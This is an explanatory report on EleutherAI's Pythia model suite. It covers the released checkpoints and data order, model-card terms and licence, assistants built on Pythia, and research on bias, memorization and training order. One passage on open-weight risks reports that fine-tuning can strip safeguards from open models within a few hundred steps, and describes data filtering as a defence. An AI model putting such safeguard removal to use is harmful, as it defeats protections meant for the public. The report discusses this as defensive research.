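# EleutherAI's Pythia Model Cards and 2023 Release Paper

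## What is Pythia, and why were its checkpoints and data order released?

Pythia is a suite of 16 language models that EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research institute, released in 2023 for research on how such models learn. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. Developers who release a model often publish only its final weights. EleutherAI also published 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, which are copies saved during training, along with the training text and the data order, the exact sequence in which training used that text.

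All 16 Pythia models are base models. EleutherAI trained them only to predict the next token and never tuned them to follow instructions, so they do not answer questions the way ChatGPT does. They are small and old by 2026 standards.

EleutherAI began as a Discord server in July 2020. According to its website, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, in the open. The group released several models of its own, the largest of which was GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, and incorporated as a nonprofit a year later.

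Three kinds of document describe Pythia. The release paper, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Each model also has a model card, a short description of the model, its intended uses and its limits. The website Hugging Face hosts the cards alongside the models, which are available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The third document is the README, the front page of the project's code repository on GitHub. EleutherAI has revised it several times, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, holds a copy from March 2025. "Pythia" here means the retrained suite that replaced a preliminary one on 31 March 2023.

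### Sixteen models, one training schedule

The suite has eight model sizes, and EleutherAI trained each size twice. It trained the standard models on the Pile, its 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles and computer code. For the deduplicated models, it used a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. EleutherAI identified these documents with MinHashLSH, which estimates how much documents overlap without comparing every pair in full, using a similarity threshold of 0.87. Earlier researchers had recommended deduplicating training text so that models perform better and memorize less of it.

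EleutherAI gives the dimensions in the card for Pythia-12B, the largest model:

| Model | All parameters | Without embeddings | Layers | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 70,426,624 | 18,915,328 | 6 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 162,322,944 | 85,056,000 | 12 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 405,334,016 | 302,311,424 | 24 | 0.0003 |
| 1B | 1,011,781,632 | 805,736,448 | 16 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 1,414,647,808 | 1,208,602,624 | 24 | 0.0002 |
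| 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | 2,517,652,480 | 32 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6,857,302,016 | 6,444,163,072 | 32 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 11,846,072,320 | 11,327,027,200 | 36 | 0.00012 |

Embeddings are the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back again, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The models are named for their total parameter counts, but Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings as the measure of size for most analyses. The largest model has about 168 times as many total parameters as the smallest, but about 599 times as many without embeddings, because embeddings make up nearly three quarters of the 70M model and under a twentieth of the 12B one.

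Training runs in steps, and each step is one update of the weights. For every step, the training program takes a batch of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. The totals follow:

- 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step
- 143,000 × 2,097,152 = 299,892,736,000 tokens per model

EleutherAI trained each Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens to match GPT-3 and Meta's OPT suite. The standard Pile holds 334 billion tokens, so the standard models were trained on about 90% of it. (The paper also gives the Pile's size as 300 billion in one place, but 334 billion is the count it gives for Pythia's tokenizer.) The deduplicated Pile holds only 207 billion tokens, so training on it took about 1.45 passes. The second pass begins near step 98,700, and researchers can study the effect of repeated text by comparing checkpoints from before and after that point.

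Within each half of the suite, models of all eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. The training data differs between the halves because one half's data excludes the duplicates.

EleutherAI saved a checkpoint at step 0, when the weights are still random, then at ten early steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. That makes 154 checkpoints per model, or 2,464 across the suite. The early ones are for people who study how abilities first form. The first eleven fall within the first 0.4% of training, and the later ones are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

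### From a checkpoint to the text behind it

On Hugging Face each checkpoint is a branch, a named version of the model's files. To load the 70M deduplicated model as it stood after 3,000 steps, a researcher names the branch in a single call:

```python
model = GPTNeoXForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "EleutherAI/pythia-70m-deduped", revision="step3000")
```

Without the `revision` argument the call returns the finished model, which is identical to the branch `step143000`.

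At step 3,000, the model has trained on 3,000 × 1,024 = 3,072,000 sequences, or about 6.3 billion tokens, roughly 2% of its training. To read those sequences, according to the copy of the README at Ecosyste.ms, a researcher first downloads the shuffled Pile, which EleutherAI has already tokenized and put in a fixed order, and joins the pieces into one file with a script from the repository. A second script, `batch_viewer.py`, takes a start and an end step (here 0 and 3,000) and writes out the batches between them.

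Each row of the output holds 2,049 tokens rather than 2,048 because the model must predict the next token at every position, and the extra token is the correct answer for the last position. Rows can begin in the middle of a document because EleutherAI joined the documents, with a marker between them, before cutting the text into sequences.

One extraction works for all eight model sizes in that half of the suite. EleutherAI advises against rebuilding the token files from the raw Pile because the rebuilt files might not preserve the data order.

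### What earlier suites lacked

Biderman and colleagues set three requirements for a model suite that scientists could use. Public access requires that anyone can get the models and their training data. Training provenance requires checkpoints that researchers can link to the exact data used up to that point, a single data order shared by all models, and a documented training procedure. Consistency across scale requires models that span several orders of magnitude in size and share a design reasonably close to common practice for large models.

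They then surveyed the suites in common use and found none that met all three. Their comparison includes these figures:

| Suite | Developer | Checkpoints released | Range of sizes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1 | 124M to 1.5B | 4 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 1 | about 350M to 175B (estimate) | 4 |
| T5 | Google | 1 | 60M to 11B | 5 |
| OPT | Meta | 2 | 125M to 175B | 9 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 8 | 560M to 176B | 5 |
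| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 30 | 125M to 20B | 6 |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 154 | 70M to 12B | 8 |

For each suite, the checkpoint column gives the number of checkpoints for the model with the fewest. This understates what some suites released. Some OPT models, for example, had more than two public checkpoints, though still fewer than ten. The rule is still defensible, because a study of how learning changes with model size needs checkpoints at every size.

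The alternatives to Pythia had problems for researchers. GPT-3 was available only through a paid service that limited what they could study. Meta had not published OPT's training data. BLOOM came close to being suitable, but when its training became unstable, its developers rewound it and skipped the sequences that caused the problem, which left small undocumented differences between the models. EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models, which people often treated as a suite, differed from each other in code, tokenizer and data order.

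Pythia's developers drew up this comparison using criteria they had built the models to meet, but Pythia's lead in checkpoints is large enough to hold however the criteria are scored. EleutherAI adds in the README that its 154 checkpoints for the 12B size outnumbered all previously released partly trained models with 12 billion parameters or more.

### Why a causal question needs a known order

Comparing two finished models from different developers cannot show whether a feature of the training text, such as how often "he" and "she" appear, causes a bias in the model. The models will also differ in design, in settings and in thousands of other features of the text, any of which could explain the result.

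A saved training record allows a cleaner test:

1. Load a checkpoint from late in training.
2. Take the sequences that training used from that point to the end, in their original order.
3. Change one thing in them, for example by swapping the pronouns.
4. Continue training on the altered text and compare the result with the model that EleutherAI released.

The released model serves as the control. If its data order were unknown, the new run would have to use a different order, and a difference in bias between the two models could come from either the pronouns or the order. Biderman and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that data order alone can affect a model's measured bias.

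For step 4, a researcher needs the optimizer state as well as the weights to resume training exactly. The optimizer state is a set of running averages that the training program uses to compute its next update, and it takes up a lot of storage. EleutherAI put it online only for the final training step and asked anyone who needed earlier states to get in touch.

The order also matters for simpler questions, such as how many times a certain name had appeared in the training data by step 65,000. Counting across the whole Pile would give the wrong answer, because training had used only part of it by then. Because models of every size used the same batches, a difference between the 70M and 12B models at the same step cannot come from the text. The paper demonstrates these uses in three case studies, on gender bias, memorization and term frequency.

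A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including its starting weights and data order. The suite originally used one seed (1234) throughout, so it couldn't show whether a finding would recur in a run with a different seed. Biderman and colleagues considered repeating the runs but decided against it because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. EleutherAI later trained nine more seeds at the smaller sizes, up to 410 million parameters, including two sizes added to the suite, 14 million and 31 million.

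### Control before performance

EleutherAI designed the models to be comparable, and accepted that some choices might make them worse.

EleutherAI trained every Pythia model with a batch size of 2,097,152 tokens. Researchers widely believed that small models needed small batches for stable training, but EleutherAI saw no instability, even though this was four to eight times the usual batch size for models under a billion parameters. Because the batch size is the same, all models in the same half of the suite have seen the same tokens at any given step. The large batches also let EleutherAI train the small models on more processors and finish sooner.

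All sizes also share one architecture, a transformer (the standard neural network for language) that largely follows GPT-3. In each layer, attention, which relates tokens to one another, runs in parallel with the feedforward block, which processes each token separately. The older design runs them one after the other. Developers of large models had adopted the parallel arrangement for speed, but the usual advice was to avoid it below about 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI used it at every size. It expected this to hurt the small models' performance and was surprised that they scored about the same as OPT models of equal size.

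Many models use one embedding table both to turn tokens into numbers and to turn numbers back into tokens. Pythia uses separate ("untied") tables for these two steps because earlier work suggested that this makes it easier to study how a model's internal computations produce its output (interpretability research).

The suite is also English only, and Biderman and colleagues give three reasons. They knew what was in the Pile but did not feel qualified to vet the large multilingual datasets, some of which were of doubtful quality. No multilingual dataset was as widely used as the Pile, and they had no multilingual test suite as thorough as their English one. Results from Pythia may therefore not hold for models trained on several languages.

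Pythia only partly controls for differences other than size. The learning rate falls as the models grow, and depth does not rise steadily with size. The 1B model has 16 layers, fewer than the 410M model's 24. Comparing two sizes therefore means comparing two reasonable designs for those sizes, which differ in more than parameter count.

Few outside groups could have made such a record themselves. Training one model of each size took 136,070 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100s, and EleutherAI did this four times, training each of the suite's two halves and then retraining both. The company Stability AI supplied the computing power.

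### The reasons EleutherAI gave

The documents differ in the reasons they give for the release. The paper presents it as a way to advance scientific understanding. Researchers already knew that language models improve in regular ways as they grow, but had done little to connect this with what happens during training. Biderman and colleagues attribute much of this gap to a lack of suitable public models. Most existing work on the connection used models or checkpoints that nobody else could examine. The paper also discusses harms, such as bias and the memorization of text that a developer would not want memorized, but it does not argue that releasing Pythia would make advanced AI safer.

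EleutherAI puts interpretability first in the model cards, where it describes Pythia as a collection of models developed "to facilitate interpretability research" and offers it as a controlled setting for experiments. The README lists interpretability, learning dynamics, ethics and transparency. That wording may be later than the release, since EleutherAI substantially rewrote the README in July 2024.

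EleutherAI's safety argument for releasing models appears in its other writing, most of it older. Its 2021 essay *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends the plan to build and publish a model like GPT-3. The essay argues that some safety research, especially interpretability, needs direct access to a large model's weights. It also argues that because GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe, models of that scale were evidently not dangerous enough to end the world, and researchers could study them before more dangerous ones arrived. EleutherAI thought secrecy would achieve little, because OpenAI had already shown that scaling up a known design works and any well-funded group could repeat it. Delay would not solve the problem of machine-made propaganda either, which EleutherAI thought called for study and countermeasures.

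The essay also said that EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, since nobody could know what it might do. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) judged the risk of releasing its model acceptable because the groups pushing capabilities hardest already had better ones, but cautioned that this argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release."

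Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, defend the slightly different practice of doing research in public from the first discussion onward. They report that early members wanted a model like GPT-3 to be open to scrutiny so that its dangers would not stay hidden. They concede that some research can do harm as well as good, and that a group that talks in public cannot vet every conversation the way it vets a major release.

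Applying this to Pythia takes some inference. By early 2023 other organizations were releasing large models, and EleutherAI announced in its *year two preface* that it was now free to do the research it had wanted the models for, on interpretability, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and learning dynamics. EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* lists a project called "interpreting-across-time" among its recent interpretability work. This is very probably Pythia, which the README titles "Interpreting Transformers Across Time and Scale". EleutherAI as an organization therefore seems to have seen such work as a contribution to safety, even though the paper gives scientific reasons for it.

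### The misuse objection

The main argument against open release concerns weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) grants that open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, help research. But users can remove their safeguards more easily, and developers can't recall the weights once they are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards in place.

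The objection is weak against Pythia itself, because its base models have no safety training to remove and its largest model is smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, which had already been public for a year. Pythia's main addition to what was already public was the record of its training. Publishing that record goes further than releasing weights. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include data and code, and gives Pythia as an example.

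The objection is much stronger against the 2021 essay if the essay is read as a general rule. When it said that models of the current scale were safe to publish, it meant the scale of models in 2021. Its case against delay also looks weaker now. The UK's AI Security Institute argued in 2026 that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare for new hacking capabilities before these become available without safeguards. If that is right, a delay of some months is worth having even when the technology will eventually spread.

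EleutherAI has since worked on the problem itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project with AISI, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that outsiders could consistently undo existing safeguards on open models within a few hundred steps of further training. To keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, they removed text on hazardous biology from the training data and trained new models with the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training designed to put the knowledge back, and the filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one of several layers of defence.

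## What do the model cards allow, and what do they warn against?

EleutherAI put its advice on using Pythia in the model cards. The card for the largest model, *pythia-12b*, has the same text on use and limits as the 6.9B card, apart from the model's name.

### Intended and out-of-scope uses

EleutherAI intends Pythia primarily for research on the behaviour, functionality and limitations of large language models. It also allows users to fine-tune Pythia-12B (train it further on new data) and adapt it for deployment if they comply with the Apache 2.0 licence. It asks anyone who does this to do their own risk and bias assessment.

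Deployment of the models as released is out of scope. EleutherAI writes that the suite is not a product and "cannot be used for human-facing interactions". This could be a ban or a blunt way of calling the models unsuitable. The second reading fits the context better. EleutherAI goes on to warn of harmful or offensive text and asks readers to evaluate the risks of their particular use case, which would be pointless if it had already banned that use.

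Translation and writing in other languages are also out of scope, since the models are English only. EleutherAI says Pythia-12B does not respond as ChatGPT does because EleutherAI has not fine-tuned it for common commercial purposes, such as chatbots or genre prose, while OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A base model may answer a question, or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

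### Accuracy, bias and offensive text

EleutherAI tells users never to rely on Pythia-12B for factually accurate output, because a likely continuation of a text may not be true. For instance, a popular myth may appear in the training text more often than its correction. EleutherAI makes no exception, even for the school science on which it tested the model.

The other main warning is about the training data. The Pile contains profanity and lewd or otherwise offensive text, and EleutherAI refers readers to the Pile paper for documented biases on gender, religion and race. EleutherAI also warns that the model may produce socially unacceptable text even when the prompt contains nothing explicitly offensive. Screening prompts is therefore not enough, and someone has to check the output.

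EleutherAI recommends that a human curate the outputs before other people see them, and asks users to tell their audience that Pythia-12B generated the text. So it expected some of the model's writing to reach the public. The out-of-scope clause is best read as advice against live interaction, where nobody checks the output before the reader sees it.

### Is Pythia "research-only"?

EleutherAI advises against deploying the models as they are but expressly permits deploying adapted versions, so "research-only" is a poor description of these terms. The licence is even more permissive.

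The Apache Software Foundation wrote the *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) for software. It lets anyone copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the licensed work, free of charge and irrevocably. It also grants the patent rights needed to use the work, though anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses those rights. Those who pass the work on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They may release their modified version under different terms.

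The licence provides the work "as is", without warranty. Contributors are not liable for damages unless the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing. Users are solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate, and they get no general right to use the licensor's trademarks.

None of this limits the purpose for which someone may use the work. The Apache Software Foundation defines the licence as Sections 1 to 9 of its text, which do not include a model card. The card names Apache 2.0 as the licence without amendment, and where EleutherAI permits deployment, its only condition is compliance with that licence. EleutherAI words the risk assessment as a request, with "please". One could still argue that "cannot be used" adds a condition of EleutherAI's own, but the rest of the card's wording weighs against that reading.

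A company that put unmodified Pythia-12B into a public chatbot would therefore be ignoring EleutherAI's advice but, on the plain wording of the licence, would not be breaching it. Other law would still apply. The company would face no technical barrier either, since Hugging Face displays ready-made commands for running the model as a server on the same page as the card. The advice still has some value, because a company that ignored it would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned.

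Other developers put limits on use in the licence itself. Meta AI released its OPT models under a noncommercial licence that also bars military, surveillance and biometric uses, according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licences. BigScience also restricted the use of BLOOM through its licence. OpenRAIL-M, a related BigScience licence in the same database, applies additional terms to both the model and anything derived from it.

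### Assistants built on Pythia

At least two groups almost immediately used the permission to adapt Pythia. In April 2023, the software company Databricks released Dolly 2.0, a version of Pythia tuned to follow instructions. Other recent models of this kind had been trained on text derived from GPT-3. According to Willison's *Free Dolly*, Databricks instead recruited 5,000 employees to help write 15,000 pairs of requests and responses.

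Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* describes the model as "licensed for commercial use" under the MIT licence, which is also permissive. Databricks says Dolly is "not a state-of-the-art" model and lists many weaknesses, including mathematics, programming, dates, factual errors and a poor sense of humour. It also found that Dolly had lost some of the original model's abilities, such as writing well-formatted letters.

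Databricks says less about risk and bias. It warns that Dolly is likely to reflect objectionable content in the Pile, sometimes through subtle associations, and that the employees who wrote the new training data do not represent the world's population. The warning about the Pile refers to GPT-J, an older EleutherAI model, as if it were Dolly's base, so Databricks probably copied the passage from the card for the first Dolly. The seven benchmarks Databricks reports all measure ability. Dolly's combined score was 0.568, barely above Pythia-12B's 0.560, and on one set of yes-or-no questions it scored 57%, compared with Pythia-12B's 67%. Microsoft's Azure catalogue also lists *dolly-v2-12b*, with the same caution about performance.

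The volunteer project Open Assistant started even earlier. For its first Pythia model, it fine-tuned the deduplicated 12B model on about 22,000 human demonstrations of assistant conversations collected through its website before 7 March 2023. It published sample outputs dated 9 March, three weeks before EleutherAI replaced the preliminary models (v0), so it almost certainly built this assistant on v0.

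Its contributors released the model under Apache 2.0 and linked to the limitations in EleutherAI's card. They added that it failed "horribly" at maths and coding questions, could give convincing replies that were completely made up, and was usable only in English.

The card for the project's fourth model does not repeat these warnings. It has no limitations section and no assessment of risk or bias, so people who read only that card will not see the warnings about the base model. Open-Assistant did publish detailed training settings for the model, which list conversation data in 20 languages even though the base model was English only. Hugging Face has shown 474,828 monthly downloads for this model and 133,722 for Pythia-12B, though the two counts may come from different months and automated downloads can inflate both.

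### How the card changed

Biderman and colleagues credit their co-author Aviya Skowron with writing the documentation, including the model card. The edit history of EleutherAI's *pythia-12b* (2023) shows three edits from the account avi-skowron on 29 March 2023, two days before the retrained suite replaced v0. The first has the message "updated model card", and the others fix wording and the number of checkpoints. A fourth edit, on 8 June 2023, corrected a batch size and added the paper, and there were no more by July 2024.

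The old models are still online with cards of their own. EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b-v0* and its successor, EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b*, differ in these places:

| Passage | v0 card | Current card |
|---|---|---|
| Human-facing use | Out of scope, with no example of harm | Adds that the model may generate harmful or offensive text, and asks users to evaluate the risks of their use case |
| Next-token prediction | The token "deemed statistically most likely" may not give accurate text | The token "used by the model" may not give accurate text |
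| ChatGPT | Fine-tuned to "understand" instructions better | Fine-tuned to "follow" instructions better |
| Checkpoints | 143 | 154 |
| Plotted ARC results | Challenge set | Easy set |
| Changelog | None | Four changes since v0 |

The current card's warning about harmful text is only partly new. EleutherAI had already warned in the v0 card, under limitations, that the model might produce socially unacceptable text. The current card also gives this risk as a reason not to use the model in human-facing applications. The *pythia-12b-deduped-v0* card has the same advice on use as the 6.9B v0 card and lacks the same sentences, so the difference is not limited to one model size.

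The single-word changes make the text more accurate, though EleutherAI does not explain them. Programs that generate text often draw the next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. The revised sentence covers whichever token the program uses, not just the most likely. "Follow" is also a weaker claim than "understand", because ChatGPT could follow an instruction without comprehending it.

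In the changelog, EleutherAI lists what it altered when it retrained the suite:

- Every size now uses batches of about 2 million tokens. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models had used 4 million.
- EleutherAI added the eleven earliest checkpoints.
- Training used Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention.
- The learning rate now falls to a tenth of its peak at every size. In v0 it had fallen to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models.

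EleutherAI reports that retraining did not affect benchmark performance. The changelog covers only the training runs, so readers have to compare the two cards to find how the warnings changed.

EleutherAI's later card, *PolyPythias*, is stricter. It covers the models EleutherAI trained with extra seeds, which are "released for research purposes only" and not intended for production systems. EleutherAI kept the warnings about harmful content and the lack of instruction tuning, and added that nothing filters the outputs for safety or accuracy. It dropped the permission to adapt the models for deployment, the request for a risk assessment, and the advice on curating and labelling outputs. But the licence is still Apache 2.0, so "research purposes only" is no more binding than the softer wording on the main suite.

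The README passage on the optimizer states, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms, has no advice on use.

### Benchmarks in the card, and missing tests

In the 12B card EleutherAI plots the suite's results on five standard benchmarks against those of OPT and BLOOM. It writes that Pythia models "match or exceed" similar models of the same size, such as those in the OPT and GPT-Neo suites, although the plots do not include GPT-Neo. The same phrase is in the v0 cards. Biderman and colleagues are more modest in the paper, where they write that Pythia performs "very similarly" to OPT and BLOOM. Their scores for Pythia-6.9B and the nearest OPT model, in per cent correct, favour the modest version:

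| Benchmark | Task | Pythia-6.9B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| PIQA | Choose the physically sensible answer | 75.2 | 76.3 |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two things a sentence refers to | 60.9 | 65.3 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer easier school science questions | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| SciQ | Answer science exam questions | 89.7 | 90.1 |

OPT leads on four of the five scores. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.7 to 1.4 points, so only OPT's lead on WinoGrande is clearly more than noise. At other sizes, the models differ more than "very similarly" implies. On LAMBADA, Pythia-160M scores five points below OPT-125M, while Pythia-410M scores more than six points above OPT-350M.

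The card's plots switch from ARC-Challenge to ARC-Easy, more likely because the harder set barely separates the small models than because the easier one flatters Pythia. On ARC-Challenge, the 70M, 160M and 410M models scored 18%, 19% and 21%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four answers. Pythia-6.9B scores slightly above OPT-6.7B on both sets.

The card's five benchmarks all measure ability. The card reports no test of how often the models produce toxic text, how biased they are, how useful they would be for fraud or propaganda, or whether they have dangerous knowledge of subjects such as biology or hacking. The paper's eight main benchmarks also measure ability, although Biderman and colleagues measured gender bias in one of their case studies. The card omits those results and refers instead to biases documented in the Pile, which are evidence about the training text rather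 than each model's behavior.

The lack of tests for dangerous capabilities is easy to excuse, because developers did not yet run them routinely in early 2023 and a base model of this size was unlikely to give an attacker much help. The lack of a toxicity test is harder to defend, because established tests existed and EleutherAI was warning users about toxic output. EleutherAI also asked users who adapted a model to assess its risks and biases, but the card gave them no baseline for comparison.

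## What have the checkpoints and data order shown?

The release paper has three case studies, but only the one on gender bias is an experiment. Biderman and colleagues altered the training text and observed what changed. To study memorization and term frequency, they looked for patterns in the existing models. Later work has complicated the result on memorization.

### Changing the pronouns

The team took checkpoints of the deduplicated models with 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters from 21 billion tokens (7%) before the end of training. They then trained each one on the remaining text in its original order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also did this over the last 63 billion tokens (21%). The released models served as controls.

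The Pythia paper measures bias with two existing tests. In WinoBias, the model is given a sentence about people in different jobs and chooses a pronoun for one of them. In one example, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model must replace "the librarian" with "him" or "her". A model that always picks the stereotyped pronoun scores 1, and one with no preference scores 0.5. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

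The altered text reduced stereotyping on WinoBias at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models. The models lost little of their general ability to predict text.

Since only the pronouns differed, the experiment shows that the last 7% of training can change these scores. It is less clear what the scores mean. Neither test was designed for models that generate text, so the team had to adapt both. They also used only the stereotyped half of WinoBias. If "him" and "her" are the stereotyped answer equally often in that half, a model that always preferred "her" would score 0.5 and look unbiased. That could explain a fall to 0.5, but not the 6.9B model's reversal.

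The tests also gave different results for model size. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models were more biased to begin with, but Biderman and colleagues interpreted the WinoBias results as a sign that larger models stereotype less. They used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs because earlier researchers had questioned the original. Its scores still fluctuated during training, and the team left open whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

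### Does it matter when a model sees a text?

Several of the paper's authors expected models to memorize text seen late in training best. They thought a transformer gradually works new information into its existing representations, and would have had less time to do this with recent text. If they were right, a developer could make sensitive text less likely to be memorized by placing it early in training.

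The Pythia paper counts a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. The paper calls the choice of 32 "largely arbitrary", since trying every reasonable length would have taken about as much computation as retraining the suite. The researchers tested the start of every training sequence on the 12B models and counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512.

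They then compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events occur when they are independent and their average rate is constant. If a batch contains λ memorized sequences on average, the probability that it contains exactly k is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

If λ is 2, about 13.5% of batches should contain no memorized sequences. If the rate were instead 1 in the first half of training and 3 in the second, the average would still be 2, but about 20.9% of batches would contain none, and more batches would have unusually high counts. A strong trend over training would therefore make the counts fit a Poisson distribution poorly.

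The real counts fitted a Poisson distribution extremely well, and Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization. They advised developers not to rely on moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training to reduce memorization. But they suggested putting it at the beginning so that developers could check a partly trained model and notice any memorization before training finished.

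Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that order does leave a trace. They wanted to help a developer prove that someone else's model derives from their own. Their main test works like this:

1. Sample sequences from the developer's training data and note when each one appeared.
2. Measure how likely the suspect model finds each sequence.
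3. Rank the sequences by likelihood and by position in training, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation).
4. Calculate the probability of a correlation at least that high if the suspect model were unrelated to the developer's.

If a developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model should show no correlation, whatever the data contains. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so Kuditipudi and colleagues made the test more sensitive by subtracting the log-likelihood that an unrelated reference model gives the same sequence. Pythia's standard and deduplicated models are very good references for each other because they were trained on nearly the same text in different orders.

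They tested 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that high arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The four weakest Pythia results all came from 1.4B models, and fine-tuning had badly damaged three of those.

The effect of order is small despite these tiny probabilities. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models on their own training data, the correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the rankings. The test detects such small effects because it can use up to a million sequences.

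The two findings are compatible if the 2023 result means only that order has no large effect on exact reproduction, though this is an inference from the two methods, not a result from either paper. Biderman and colleagues used a pass-or-fail measure, while likelihood can rise slightly even for text that the model is far from reproducing. Their comparison also pooled all the batches regardless of order, so it could easily miss a weak trend. In the example above, rates of 1.9 and 2.1 in the two halves of training would leave 13.6% of batches empty instead of 13.5%.

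The practical advice therefore still holds, since placing sensitive text early would give it little protection. But the paper's broader claim that location does not influence memorization is too strong. Testing the same counts for a trend across training steps would show whether exact reproduction is also more common for later text.

### Common terms and correct answers

Earlier researchers had found that models do better on questions about things that appear often in their training data. Biderman and colleagues asked when in training and at what model size this pattern arises, using counts of each term's appearances up to a given checkpoint.

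For arithmetic, the researchers asked the deduplicated models to add or multiply a number from 0 to 99 and a number from 1 to 50. They averaged accuracy for each first number and compared it with how often that number had appeared in training. For general knowledge, they used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and counted the training sequences that mentioned all the main people, places or things in a question and its answer.

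They report a "phase change" after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. From then on, accuracy correlates with frequency in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, a pattern they describe as absent from earlier checkpoints and largely absent from smaller models. Their multiplication results look more gradual. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common 10% of numbers and the least common 10%, when the prompt included four worked examples:

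| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Small and large models clearly differ, but the accuracy gap between common and rare terms was already wide at step 65,000. The gap also depended on the prompt. With no worked examples, the 2.8B model's gap never exceeded 11 points and ended at 4. The smaller models may show little correlation between term frequency and accuracy simply because they get most answers wrong, whether the terms are common or rare.

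The correlation between term frequency and accuracy does not establish that frequency causes the better answers. Pythia's design removes many differences between models, but not differences between terms. Common numbers may also be smaller or rounder, which makes them easier to multiply. Famous people appear more often in the training text, which may also describe them more clearly. A causal test would change how often chosen terms appear and retrain the model, as the team did with pronouns. The correlation can still help developers predict which facts a model will know, as Biderman and colleagues suggest.

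Another reason to doubt the 2.8B result is that Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that EleutherAI trained the released "deduplicated" 2.8B model on the standard Pile. If the case study used that model, its term counts came from the wrong version of the training data.

### Which findings survive a new seed?

All three case studies used models trained from one seed. In the *PolyPythias* paper (2025), EleutherAI and university researchers led by Oskar van der Wal and Pietro Lesci reported 45 more training runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters.

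Most runs developed similarly. Accuracy began to rise around step 1,000 regardless of the seed, and models of the same size had similar final scores. Only two runs stood out, both at 410M, with sudden spikes in training error and poor final scores. Statistics from the weights of smaller models helped to identify these bad runs, but reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which point stopping a run would save little computing.

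Models trained with different seeds had similar scores but differed in their answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A finding about average accuracy is therefore more likely to recur with another seed than a finding about which questions a model gets right.

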